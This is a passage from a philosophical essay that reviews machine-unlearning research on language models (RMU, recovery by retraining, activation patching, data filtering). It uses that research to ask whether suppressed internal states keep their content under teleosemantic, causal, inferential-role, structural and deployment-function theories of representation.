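The other family works on internal states. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Let $h(x)$ be the state at a chosen layer, $h_0(x)$ the state that the original network produced there, $u$ a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ constants. RMU minimises

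$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\big[\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\big[\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

Texts about the unwanted topic then all produce roughly the same internal state, whatever their content, so the later layers receive no useful information.

In small experiments, researchers can compare an unlearned network with the ideal, a network that never trained on the forget set. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) points out that training without that set also gives a network features of its own, which an unlearned network may lack.

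### Unused, gone or never formed

A network that has unlearned Poland's capital may still form an internal representation of Poland without using it, or it may no longer be able to form that representation. A network that never read about Poland would answer just as poorly, but it would never have had the representation.

A small calculation shows how a state can remain but go unused. Let $h$ be the state, and let a later component compute

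$$r = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b),$$

where a larger $r$ makes "Warsaw" more likely. If $w \cdot h = 1$ for texts about Poland and $b = 0$, then $r = 1$. If unlearning lowers $b$ to $-2$, then $r = 0$, although $h$ is exactly the same as before. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found this pattern in a small model, where a useful signal survived below the threshold of the component that read it, and restoring a single number partly exposed it. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

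The calculation also suggests why a method that targets a model's answers might leave its internal states intact. While the component is active, the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ includes $w\,\partial L/\partial r$. Once $w \cdot h + b$ is negative, this term is zero, so the forgetting loss no longer acts through this component on the layers that produce $h$. If every component that used the state becomes inactive, training no longer acts to remove the state.

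RMU removes the old state at the chosen layer, but a small change to the weights may bring it back. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) acknowledges that its two variants of this approach may only hide knowledge in this way. Researchers therefore have to examine the weights as well as the activations.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess from other facts, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact completely if and only if

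$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

In other words, if the organisation had been founded in the other year, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate how much information remains in a large network, so researchers estimate it by trying to recover that information.

### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

To test whether unlearned facts remain in a network's weights, Deeb and Roger had Llama 3, with eight billion weights, unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others from the set. They tested it on separate facts because retraining teaches the facts again, so quick improvement on the retrained ones would not show that they had survived. The facts were independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so learning some would not reveal the others. If the network answered the 157 better than guessing would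 allow, the information must have survived in the weights.

The researchers divided the unlearned network's accuracy after retraining by the original network's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pre-training, this ratio was at least 88% with all three methods they tried (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), so most of the information was still in the network.

The result differed for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but with the other two methods the ratio was below 35%. A network that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods came close to complete removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially. They tried only one such dataset, but their result is a reason to be cautious about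 later studies, many of which use invented facts.

The researchers also tested the procedure on a network they had built to hide facts. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, even though unlearning hadn't changed the layers that learned them. Retraining brought it back up to 83%. The procedure can therefore detect hidden facts, but failing to recover a fact doesn't prove it is gone, since each hidden fact might be stored in a different place.

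These experiments are two years old, but newer ones also show that networks can retain facts they fail to give when asked. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a network that had apparently forgotten the name of an invented author. When the researchers supplied the usual opening of the answer, without the name, the network mostly completed it correctly, with a leakage score of 0.9. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the wording of the answer.

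Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared a network's internal states before unlearning, after it, and after retraining. They worked mainly with Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, and made it forget scientific abstracts and computer code. One of their measures takes the two directions along which a layer's original states varied most, calculates how far the states have moved in that plane, and averages the result over all layers. The table shows two runs of plain loss-raising over 100 successive requests, and two of a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lists accuracy for the original, unlearned and retrained networks, in that order, and distances for the unlearned and retrained ones.

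| Unlearning | Retraining material | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, mild | forget set | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 | 11.5, 1.4 |
| 100 requests, harsh | forget set | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 | 133, 105 |
| Selected weights | half the retain set | 78.9, 37.8, 46.9 | 65.5, 55.9, 58.3 | 11.8, 9.0 |
| Selected weights | unrelated text | 78.9, 27.8, 31.5 | 65.5, 51.4, 53.5 | 26.0, 24.6 |

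After mild unlearning, the network looked ruined, but retraining restored it almost completely. Retraining used only the forget set, so it could have taught the network the abstracts and code again. The retain-set column is better evidence, because the score there rose from 6.2% to 65.0% without retraining on that material, which means those abilities had survived. In the harsh run, nothing came back because the procedure had destroyed the whole network.

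The last two rows show the closest Xu and colleagues came to lasting, targeted forgetting, and they call it only seemingly irreversible. Retraining recovered much less in the third row than in the first, although the states had moved about as far. Distance alone can't explain this difference, and the retraining material also differed. Elsewhere in the study, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

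### Letting another network read the state

Recovery experiments change the network before testing it. One can instead copy a state out of the unlearned network and give it to the original network, whose later layers still work. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this into a score. At each layer $\ell$, they measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell when the original network received a state from a network that had never trained on the fact. Call this drop $d_\ell^{\text{never}}$. They then did the same with the unlearned network's state, which gave $d_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. Over the layers where $d_\ell^{\text{never}}$ was large enough to matter, the score is

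$$\frac{\sum_\ell d_\ell^{\text{never}}\,e_\ell}{\sum_\ell d_\ell^{\text{never}}}, \qquad e_\ell = \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{d_\ell^{\text{unl}}}{d_\ell^{\text{never}}}\right)\right).$$

The score is 0 if the original network's later layers can use the state as well as they could before unlearning, and 1 if the state helps them no more than a state from a network that never learned the fact.

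They applied this to 150 versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model that had unlearned facts about invented authors by eight methods. With each method in its best configuration, scores ranged from 0.251, for a method that trains the network to answer "I don't know", to 0.871. RMU scored 0.667. A score of 0.77 best separated networks that had trained on the facts from networks that hadn't, and only two of the eight methods exceeded it. Since the facts came from fine-tuning, facts from pre-training might be even harder to remove. The score can't distinguish removal from damage, because it counts a wrecked state as fully erased.

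The same training may erase one fact from a network and leave another almost intact. In one network trained to say "I don't know", the average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and other answers.

Lee, Kim and Jo's results also qualify the evidence from geometry. CKA, which Xu and colleagues also used, was little better than chance at identifying which networks had trained on the facts. Decoding states directly into words did better but could mislead. For an author's genre, "historical fiction", that method gave an erasure score of 0.801, while copying the state into the original network gave 0.209. The state had apparently shifted so that the fixed decoder could no longer decode it, though the original network's later layers could still use it. Another geometric measure may still be useful, since *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports that how fragmented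 the activations are reflects whether knowledge is present.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, copied states in the opposite direction, from a network that had learned the invented authors to one that had not. Without copied states, the second network predicted 61% of the tokens in the answers, many of which are easy to guess. With a single copied state for each token, it predicted all of them. A state from an intermediate layer was often enough, although the earliest sufficient layer varied widely between inputs. Copying the state after the last layer would achieve the same result almost trivially. Later layers can therefore use a state that encodes the answer without being trained on that particular fact, though by that stage the state may encode little more than the next word.

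In a third experiment, reported in *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 12 methods to make an image classifier forget a category, such as birds. They then inserted the original network's bird features into the unlearned one, amplified tenfold, and measured how many birds it recognised. After most methods, accuracy rose from near zero to over 80% in at least one layer, which they interpret as evidence that the features had only been suppressed. But because the inserted features came from the original network, the result mainly shows that the later layers could still respond to them, not that the unlearned network still produced them. Even a classifier fine-tuned again without any birds reached 99.6%, which they attribute to features from its earlier pre-training. Accuracy stayed at zero only after a method that resets layers. If those layers come after the point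 of insertion, the network may still produce the bird features but has lost the layers that could respond to them.

### Networks that never had the state

Two networks can give the same answers and still differ in what they retain from earlier training. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a 100-million-weight model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to reproduce those outputs. When they then trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate.

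The fresh model had never been trained on Korean, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept. The researchers got a similar result when they used an unlearned network as the teacher instead of the English-only one. A fresh network trained on the unlearned network's outputs regained the unwanted ability much more slowly than the unlearned network did.

The counterfactual test for copying explains this. If the teacher's suppressed states had been different but still had no effect on its outputs, the student would have been the same. The student therefore copies the teacher's behaviour but not the states that no longer affect it. Training the student to match the teacher's internal activations, as in the conversions described earlier, could have passed those states on. Starting from entirely random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee, Foote and colleagues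 also tried partly scrambling the unlearned network and then repairing it by imitation. More scrambling made the network more resistant to relearning. In its strongest form, the method matched a network retrained on filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation.

Filtering the training data can also prevent the state from forming. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their stronger filter excluded 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on these threats, over ten times more than existing suppression methods withstood. A test with ordinary encyclopedia articles is more informative about internal states, because those articles could hardly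 have taught the missing facts. After further training on them, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge, while models that had only suppressed it quickly regained it.

Yet the filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They lacked stored facts about the topic but could form usable internal states about it as they read. For example, a model that never learned Poland's capital could answer "Warsaw" after reading a paragraph that names it. Filtering is also imperfect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so a filtered model may still form some states about the topic.

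### Whether an unread state has content

Deeb and Roger's deliberately built network presumably still forms a state for each forgotten birthday, though its later layers no longer use that state to answer. For a state to represent something, Harding requires that the system use the information in it, and Yetman requires that the state help produce behaviour. By either standard, the state no longer represents the birthday, even though it carries as much information as before. But on selected-function theories, a failing heart keeps its function, and a state the network no longer uses might also keep its content.

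A kiwi's tiny, vestigial wings evolved from wings that flew, but unlike the heart, they have lost their old function, which was flight. The modern-history theory of function explains this difference by counting only recent selection. Hearts have persisted because they pumped, whereas kiwis have long survived and bred without flying.

A suppressed state, like the heart, exists because of its past usefulness. It once helped the network predict text, and nothing since then has changed why it exists. Its survival proves little, however, because a useless state can last indefinitely if nobody trains the network, whereas organs that no longer help an animal tend to degenerate over generations.

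Theories of content differ on what such a state represents. On producer-based theories, a state's content depends on what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to. The philosopher Karen Neander defended such a theory for perception. If unlearning leaves the early layers unchanged, they still produce the Poland state in response to texts about Poland, as training shaped them to do. On these theories, the state then keeps its content even if nothing uses it.

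On consumer-based theories such as Millikan's, whether a state keeps its content depends on what happened to the components that read it. If every beaver in a pond went deaf, a tail slap would still mean danger, because the other beavers would still have the function of diving when they hear one, even though they would fail to perform it. If predators had instead disappeared long ago and beavers had gradually stopped responding, the slap might survive as a habit, but it would no longer have a consumer whose success depended on danger. An accident that raised the threshold of the component in the earlier calculation would be like deafness, and the Poland state would keep its content. If engineers reset the later layers and trained them on other material, the state would lose its readers and, on this theory, probably its content too. A producer-based theory would treat both changes to the network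 alike.

RMU creates a difficulty for producer-based theories. It trains the early layers to produce one fixed state whenever a text concerns the unwanted topic. Producing that state in response to the topic then seems to be the layers' function, so on these theories the state would represent the topic. But engineers chose the state's direction at random so that the later layers could not use it. A defender could accept that the state represents the topic even though the later layers don't use it, or add that a representation also needs a consumer, which would concede much to consumer-based theories.

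Sometimes a state that seems unread has a new use. A network that says "I don't know" when asked about Poland, but answers questions about Peru, must still distinguish the two countries. If the Poland state triggers the refusal, it has a consumer that succeeds only when the text is about Poland, so it keeps its content on Millikan's theory as well. This might be one reason the "I don't know" method had the lowest erasure score, though nobody has tested that explanation. The refusal doesn't require the state that encodes "Warsaw", so the same argument doesn't apply to that state.

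Whether unlearning counts as selection against the old use depends on whether we consider the network's disposition to answer "Warsaw" or the state that its later layers read. Unlearning by gradient descent, like the original training, changes weights because of the answers they lead to. If feedback can give a disposition a function, opposite feedback should be able to remove it, so the disposition has plausibly lost its function. This also weakens the comparison with deaf beavers, since the later layers stopped responding to the state because that reduced the training loss. But the state need not have lost its own function. In the calculation, feedback stopped reaching the state once the later layers stopped responding to it, so training selected against their response and left the state unchanged.

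Recovery gives some reason to think that the old function survives. When Deeb and Roger retrained a network on 628 facts, it also began to answer questions about facts that weren't in the retraining. The retraining didn't reward those answers, so if the states behind them now have the function of carrying those facts, they must have kept it from pre-training. Only the original training explains why the network gives 1948 rather than 1949 for the World Health Organization. One could object that the retraining rewarded a single general disposition to answer questions about dates, and that this gave all the relevant states their current functions, but such a disposition can't explain the choice of year.

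## Theories of content that do not look to training history

On theories of selected function, a state can keep its content because of what it once did, even if nothing reads it any more. Critics object that what a state stands for now shouldn't depend on how it came about. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that this dependence on history makes the theories controversial, but that they explain error better than other naturalistic theories do. A theory that doesn't appeal to history therefore needs another explanation of how a state can be wrong.

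### An accidental duplicate

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that Swampman had no thoughts, since he couldn't recognise friends he had never met. Many philosophers have the opposite intuition and use the case as an objection to teleosemantics. Swampman has no history of selection or learning, so a strict version of the theory implies that he has no beliefs.

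Millikan replies, as she did about the duplicate's heart, that her theory describes actual things. She adds that human beings are a historical kind, united by descent, so what we know about people's beliefs could be true of Swampman only by accident. Shea objects that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as people do, because falling depends on his present mass, and Millikan needs a reason why content should depend on descent when falling doesn't. Neander compares Swampman with Swampcow, an accidental duplicate of a cow. Anyone would call it a cow, but biologists who classify animals by descent would exclude it, and nobody thinks this refutes their classification. If it is also up to science to classify mental states, an intuition about Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics either.

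Papineau once overruled the intuition in this way, but *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* reports that he changed his mind after a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. It clearly wouldn't, and the obvious reason is that Swamppeople make plans and form relationships, which requires states with content. Papineau now distinguishes the role that beliefs play in everyday thinking from whatever fills that role. H₂O fills the role of the colourless, drinkable liquid we call water. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert would gladly drink some other liquid that filled it, but that isn't evidence against the chemistry of actual water. Similarly, teleosemantics claims only that states with a history of selection fill the belief role in the actual world, so merely possible cases are irrelevant.

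Papineau discusses a case from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson in which a part is replaced. Surgeons plan to restore a patient's lost beliefs with a silicon implant. Overnight, an exact copy of the implant forms by chance in the laboratory, and the surgeons install the copy by mistake. If the copy works, it would be absurd for the patient to complain that it had no history of selection. Papineau answers that the patient cares about the role the implant plays, and that no such implant exists.

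This answer is weaker for networks. Papineau accepts that actual exceptions would count against the theory if there were enough of them, and whenever engineers calculate an edit, they produce values that training never preserved. Some of these values may fill the same role as trained ones. Papineau could reply that a designed part has a history of a sort, through its designer's beliefs and desires. But the designer's purpose can supply the wrong standard of truth, as it did in the edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome. The theory then has to rely on the training of the later layers.

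Papineau (2022) has since defended the stronger claim that a history of selection is part of the nature of mental representation. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, describes the usual reply, that representation is a scientific kind and Swampman isn't a real example of it, and argues that the thought experiment can instead illustrate how scientists reason. Research on networks gives Richmond's argument some support. People who probe a network or copy its activations rarely consult its training records first, and they would treat a network that had formed by chance the same way.

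Shea accepts that a simple accidental system has no content at first, like the machine that had never recharged. But he thinks it gets content soon after it starts to interact and learn. Suppose a system that formed by chance reliably catches moving objects. A little practice with feedback would be enough to make catching its task, and an alteration that made it miss could then cause misrepresentation. Shea also allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start, because his theory covers only simpler states.

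If the weights of an accidental duplicate of a language model stayed fixed, the duplicate could answer questions for years without learning from any of them. On Shea's account, its states would gain content only if somebody trained it further, or if adopting it for a purpose were enough.

Besides Swampman, Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, mentions the complaints against historical theories that we often don't know the relevant history and that a state's past has no causal power now. The first complaint is weaker for networks than for frogs, since a company can record every stage of training. But outsiders rarely see those records, and even the company would find it hard to work out which updates preserved the Poland state.

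### Dependence among causes

Fodor, who made the disjunction problem famous, also proposed a solution called asymmetric dependence. In the example of Joan, both cats and small foxes cause the same state. On Fodor's theory, the state stands for cats if foxes would stop causing it when cats did, but cats would still cause it if foxes stopped. The theory needs no history because it doesn't matter how these dependences arose.

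The Poland state might meet this condition. Suppose that it forms when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \ge 1,$$

where $x_1$ measures how Central European a text seems and $x_2$ how much it mentions things found only in Poland. Texts about Poland have the values $(1,1)$, and a description of Slovakia has the values $(1,0)$. If the weights are $(1.2,0.8)$, the scores are 2 and 1.2, so both texts produce the state. The smallest change to the weights that prevents texts about Poland from producing it lowers each weight by just over 0.5. Slovakia's score then falls below 0.7, so the description stops producing the state too. But the smallest change that stops the Slovakia description lowers only $w_1$, by just over 0.2, and Poland still scores almost 1.8. Slovakia depends on Poland and not the reverse, so the state stands for Poland and is wrong about Slovakia.

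However, this result depends on how we measure the size of a change. If engineers triple $x_2$ and divide $w_2$ by three, the network gives the same output as before for every input. But the smallest change that stops texts about Poland from producing the state now lowers $w_1$ by about 0.1 and the new $w_2$ by about 0.3. After that change, the description of Slovakia still scores about 1.1 and therefore produces the state. The dependence has disappeared, although the rescaling did not affect the network's behavior. Fodor states his condition in terms of laws and could reject this measure, but he would need another way to decide which imagined changes are relevant.

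If he had one, his theory would have simple implications for replacement. A module that matched the old one by chance would preserve every content, because the causes would be the same. Editing what Poland's key retrieves would not change the key's content. After fine-tuning or unlearning, a state's content would depend on its present causes, even if no later layer used it. The Poland state would still stand for Poland in the invented case where the later layers process it as if it were the Peru state.

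The theory also seems to favour text-directed content. Poland affects a text-only network only through texts. If texts about Poland stopped producing the state, Poland would no longer affect it. But those texts could still produce the state if writers had invented the country. Fodor could object that no single type of text always produces the state, since there are endless ways to write about Poland. That rules out a particular wording as the content, but not the broader property of being a text about Poland.

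### Inferential role and similar contents

Inferential role theories hold that a state's content depends on how it relates to other states, including what it leads to. The Poland state leads to "Warsaw" when the question is about the capital and to "Polish" when it is about the language. A perfect swap preserves this role whatever the replacement part's history. If no other part of the network uses a state after unlearning, that state has lost at least the effects that were part of its role. In the Peru case, the state has the causes of the old Poland state and the effects of the old Peru state, so its content depends on how much weight the theory gives to each.

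The usual objection is that these theories lead to holism, on which a state's content depends on all its connections. Changing one weight has a slight effect on many of the transitions between a network's states, and those states connect to others. If every connection helps to determine content, almost any replacement step changes the content of every state. An edit could never correct a belief about Poland, because the edited network would no longer have the same concept of Poland. Fine-tuning for a new task would replace all of a network's concepts at once.

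If only some connections determine content, such as the one from "Poland" to "country", we need a way to choose them. Since the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine attacked the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, many philosophers have doubted that there is a principled way to do this.

Paul Churchland preferred to compare contents by similarity rather than identity. He identified a state's content with its position in activation space relative to the network's other states, so a small change to the weights usually changes content only slightly. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can compare positions in two spaces only if their dimensions mean the same things. The comparison would then presuppose the sameness of content that similarity was meant to replace.

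In reply, Churchland adopted a measure by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell that does not require shared dimensions. They calculated the distance between every pair of states within each network and correlated the two sets of distances. CKA works similarly, so engineers who use it to check a swap are applying something close to Churchland's test of content. Neither measure can detect the double swap in the earlier four-country example, which makes the old later layers answer "Lima" for Poland.

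Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose each replacement step alters a randomly chosen 1% of a state's connections. Any two successive versions are 99% alike, but after 100 steps the share of connections that no step has altered is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If 90% similarity is enough for two states to have the same content, each step preserves the content but the whole series doesn't. Someone who accepts only degrees of similarity avoids this contradiction, but has trouble explaining what makes an answer true. If the edited network's answer "Kraków" is about Poland, it is false. If the state's content is only 90% similar to its old content, it is unclear which country must have Kraków as its capital for the answer to be true.

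### Maps that a system uses

Structural correspondence theories connect states to the world by comparing relations among the states with relations among things outside the network. Formally, there is a correspondence if some function $f$ assigns a thing to each state so that

$$R(a,b) \iff S\big(f(a),f(b)\big)$$

for all states $a$ and $b$, where $R$ is a relation among states and $S$ a relation among things. $R$ and $S$ can be different relations. For example, closeness in activation space can correspond to similarity in colour. Williams cites a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared BERT and two other language models' states for words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" with a standard three-dimensional scheme of colours. They found a modest but statistically significant match, although the models had trained only on text.

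The existence of a correspondence isn't enough to give states content, because correspondences are too easy to find. Given any four states and any relation among four countries, one can define a relation among the states that mirrors it. Restricting $R$ to a natural relation such as distance helps, but it still doesn't distinguish Poland from Peru in the four-country example. A real network has far more states and fewer such symmetries. Williams warns that even then a match may be a coincidence, or the states may match the colours only because they match patterns in colour words, which explain the network's behaviour more directly.

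Defenders therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence, so that its success depends on how good the match is. Williams's main example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell is most active when the rat is at a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite one another. In several models of how rats plan routes, the network of cells runs without input from the current surroundings and uses these connections to find the shortest path to a goal. If the connections didn't match the layout of the locations, the rat would choose bad routes.

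Under this requirement, content depends on both a network's states and how later layers use them. Rotating every layer preserves content, since the distances between states and their use stay the same. An approximate swap preserves content to the extent that the relations later layers exploit survive. An edit can cause misrepresentation, like a map that puts one city in the wrong place but is otherwise accurate enough to identify the territory. If the rearrangement is large enough, there is no longer a particular territory for the map to be wrong about. Fine-tuning and unlearning can leave the arrangement of states intact, but the states no longer represent anything if no later layer exploits that arrangement.

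The main difficulty is saying what counts as success. In the four-country example, answering "Lima" for Poland is a failure only if the network is supposed to answer correctly. Shea and Williams originally took this standard from the network's history, so their versions of structural correspondence aren't really alternatives to theories that rely on that history. To avoid training history altogether, the theory needs another source for the standard.

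Gualtiero Piccinini bases functions on the present goals of living things. In *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), he defines the function of a trait or artefact as a stable contribution to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to helping others. A language model could have functions because it helps people with their goals. But he explains the content of neural states by a close interaction between a nervous system, a body and an environment, which a model that only processes text lacks.

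Another possible source of content is future learning. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) proposes that a representation's content is whatever it would reliably come to track better as the system responds to its own prediction errors. On this view, a new module that produces "Lima" for Poland early in its task training can already be wrong, because further learning would correct it. Buckner's theory concerns whole agents that can detect their own errors, so it applies only loosely to a module. It is also hard to apply to a finished network, whose future learning depends on what engineers decide to train it on. If they planned to fine-tune it on texts in which Kraków is Poland's capital, an answer of "Warsaw" might already count as wrong.

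### Interpreters

According to interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has the beliefs that the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. A good interpretation makes most of the system's beliefs true and its actions reasonable. Davidson also thought that a speaker's past interactions with things affect what their words mean, which is why he denied that Swampman had thoughts. But on a purely behavioural version of interpretationism, the past need not matter.

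If interpretationism goes only by behaviour, any swap that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged leaves its beliefs unchanged. After an edit, the best interpretation depends on the network's other answers. If it gives Kraków as the capital but still describes the rest of Poland correctly, the best interpretation is that it has one false belief about Poland. If nearly all its answers about "Poland" are now true of Peru, it may be better to interpret "Poland" as its name for Peru. Fine-tuning changes beliefs to the extent that it changes the pattern of answers. Unlearning is harder to classify, because the network's current answers suggest that it has forgotten the facts, while its quick recovery after retraining suggests that it hasn't. An interpretationist has to decide whether behaviour after further training counts.

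This approach applies to whole systems, whereas the question about replacement concerns particular internal states. One could extend it by interpreting the states too, accepting whichever labels best predict the effects of intervening on them. But several sets of labels may predict these effects equally well. For example, "Poland" and "a passage about Poland" may lead to the same predictions for every experiment anyone runs. An interpretationist can accept that there is then no further fact about what the state represents, but this doesn't help someone who wants the theory to decide whether the state represents the country or text about it.

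If people's interpretations give internal states their content, then that content comes from other states that have content. Piccinini points out that neural states can't get their content this way without a regress. This is a serious problem for an account of human minds, but not for an account of machines whose interpreters are people, provided that something else explains the content of people's thoughts.

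### Deployment functions

Williams relies on human intentions in a different way. He earlier followed Shea in using training history to decide what a network's task is, but he argues against this in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), listed in the July conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026). An etiological function is one that a thing has because of its causal history, such as selection or training. Williams thinks the assumption that AI systems get their representational functions this way needs more justification, because they are artefacts that people make and use for their own purposes.

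On his account, a whole system has a deployment function to do $X$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $X$. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token. A component has a deployment function to do $F$ if doing $F$ contributes to one of the system's deployment functions. If the Poland state helps the chatbot answer correctly by carrying information about Poland, carrying that information is its function, and it represents Poland.

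The second definition is a reply to Hurshman, who argued that the parts of an opaque network can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about what the parts do. Williams answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Williams argues that the minerals had the function of forming the structures because the structures helped the concrete do this. In the same way, an intention about the whole network can indirectly give a function to a state that nobody has identified.

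The example supports the inference from a known purpose to an unknown mechanism. It is less clear that the minerals have a function, as opposed to a useful effect. If a batch of concrete lacked the structures, we would call it defective, but it sounds odd to say that the minerals had malfunctioned. This may only be because minerals, unlike a feed-forward module, aren't separate working parts.

Williams argues that deployment functions meet three requirements: they allow for malfunction, they allow for misrepresentation, and they suit the explanations for which researchers attribute content. A component can malfunction because the system can fail to do what people want from it. Cummins's functions don't allow for malfunction. A component can misrepresent if its function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so. Training-based functions also meet the first two requirements,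 but Williams thinks only deployment functions meet the third. Interpretability researchers want to predict and reduce a model's failures and to build models that serve people better. They usually judge success by what people use the model for now, even if training rewarded something else.

Deployment functions and selected functions lead to different conclusions about several kinds of replacement. A new module gets a deployment function as soon as it contributes to the network's job, even if it matches the old module by chance. A pre-trained network can have states about the world without any fine-tuning on human ratings, provided that people use it to answer factual questions and the states help by carrying information about the facts. If unlearning leaves a state intact but no answer depends on it, the state has no deployment function. If people rely on a network for facts, an edit that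 makes it place the Louvre in Rome makes it misrepresent where the Louvre is, even though the engineers intended that answer. But if researchers use the edited network only to test their editing method, "Rome" is the answer they want, and on Williams's definition it is hard to see what makes the edited value wrong.

### When only the use changes

Suppose people use a chatbot for factual questions, and it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. An exam board then starts using it, with its weights unchanged, to predict which mistakes pupils will make. If the states behind the "Sydney" answer help it make these predictions because they carry information about what people commonly believe, then on Williams's account they now accurately represent those beliefs, although they misrepresented Australia's capital under the old use.

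A change of use changes content only if the new use depends on different information. If somebody uses the chatbot to write convincing lies about geography, for example, it may still need to identify the right capital to avoid naming it. Its states then contribute to the lies by carrying the same information about the world as before.

Two groups could also use the same network at once, one to get facts and the other to predict mistakes. If both send it the same question and it produces the same activations, Williams's definitions seem to give those activations two contents. He could accept this and say that a state represents something only relative to a use. Likewise, a chair can have the function of a doorstop for one person and a seat for another, without any physical difference. But if content is relative to use, a state's content may change or stay the same regardless of which parts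 engineers replace. Anyone studying how a replacement affects content would have to keep the use fixed.

This relativity is acceptable for someone who wants to know whether a network can do a particular job. It is less acceptable if content is supposed to explain why the network behaves as it does, because the network gives the same answers under both uses. Williams could reply that content explains success and failure rather than the output itself. The output "Sydney" may have the same mechanical explanation in both cases, but only one user has an error to explain.

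An example from Papineau casts some doubt on the claim that deployment functions suit these explanations better. Suppose someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If we knew all its causal powers, we would learn nothing more about them from its design history. But if we knew only that it was useful for spinning cotton, learning that someone had designed it as a bicycle would help explain its quirks. Our knowledge of networks is similarly incomplete. If a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it helps to know that training rewarded it for predicting what people write. The present use determines which answers count as failures, but training may explain why they occur, so researchers who want to predict failures have a reason to care about history.

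### Hundertmark's dilemma

A component has a deployment function only if it contributes to what the system is for, and whether it contributes depends on the rest of the system. Williams's proposal is therefore vulnerable to an argument Hundertmark made against earlier theories of mental content that do not appeal to history.

Bence Nanay holds that a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Timothy Schroeder holds that functions come from regulation, so a toad's state represents prey only if some mechanism tends to change the state when there is no prey. Hundertmark points out that both theories require whatever produces or uses the state to have a disposition, and he asks whether that disposition depends on the organism's actual body and surroundings.

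Some dispositions do depend on surroundings, as when armour makes a knight less vulnerable without changing his body. But if the dispositions behind content depend on surroundings, a creature can lose its representations too easily. On Schroeder's theory, a person in complete darkness would have no mechanism able to correct her visual states, so even a visual hallucination would have no content. On Nanay's theory, an injured animal might lose the states that guide its actions because the injury stops them from increasing its fitness, although the animal clearly still acts.

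The alternative is to ask what would happen in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include the film. Similarly, an eye in the dark could be described as part of a system that would correct its states in normal light. But the standard conditions must also include a healthy body and a suitable environment, and Hundertmark argues that how the system was designed to work determines which bodies and environments are normal. In living things, selection produces that design, so a theory that relies on it still depends on history.

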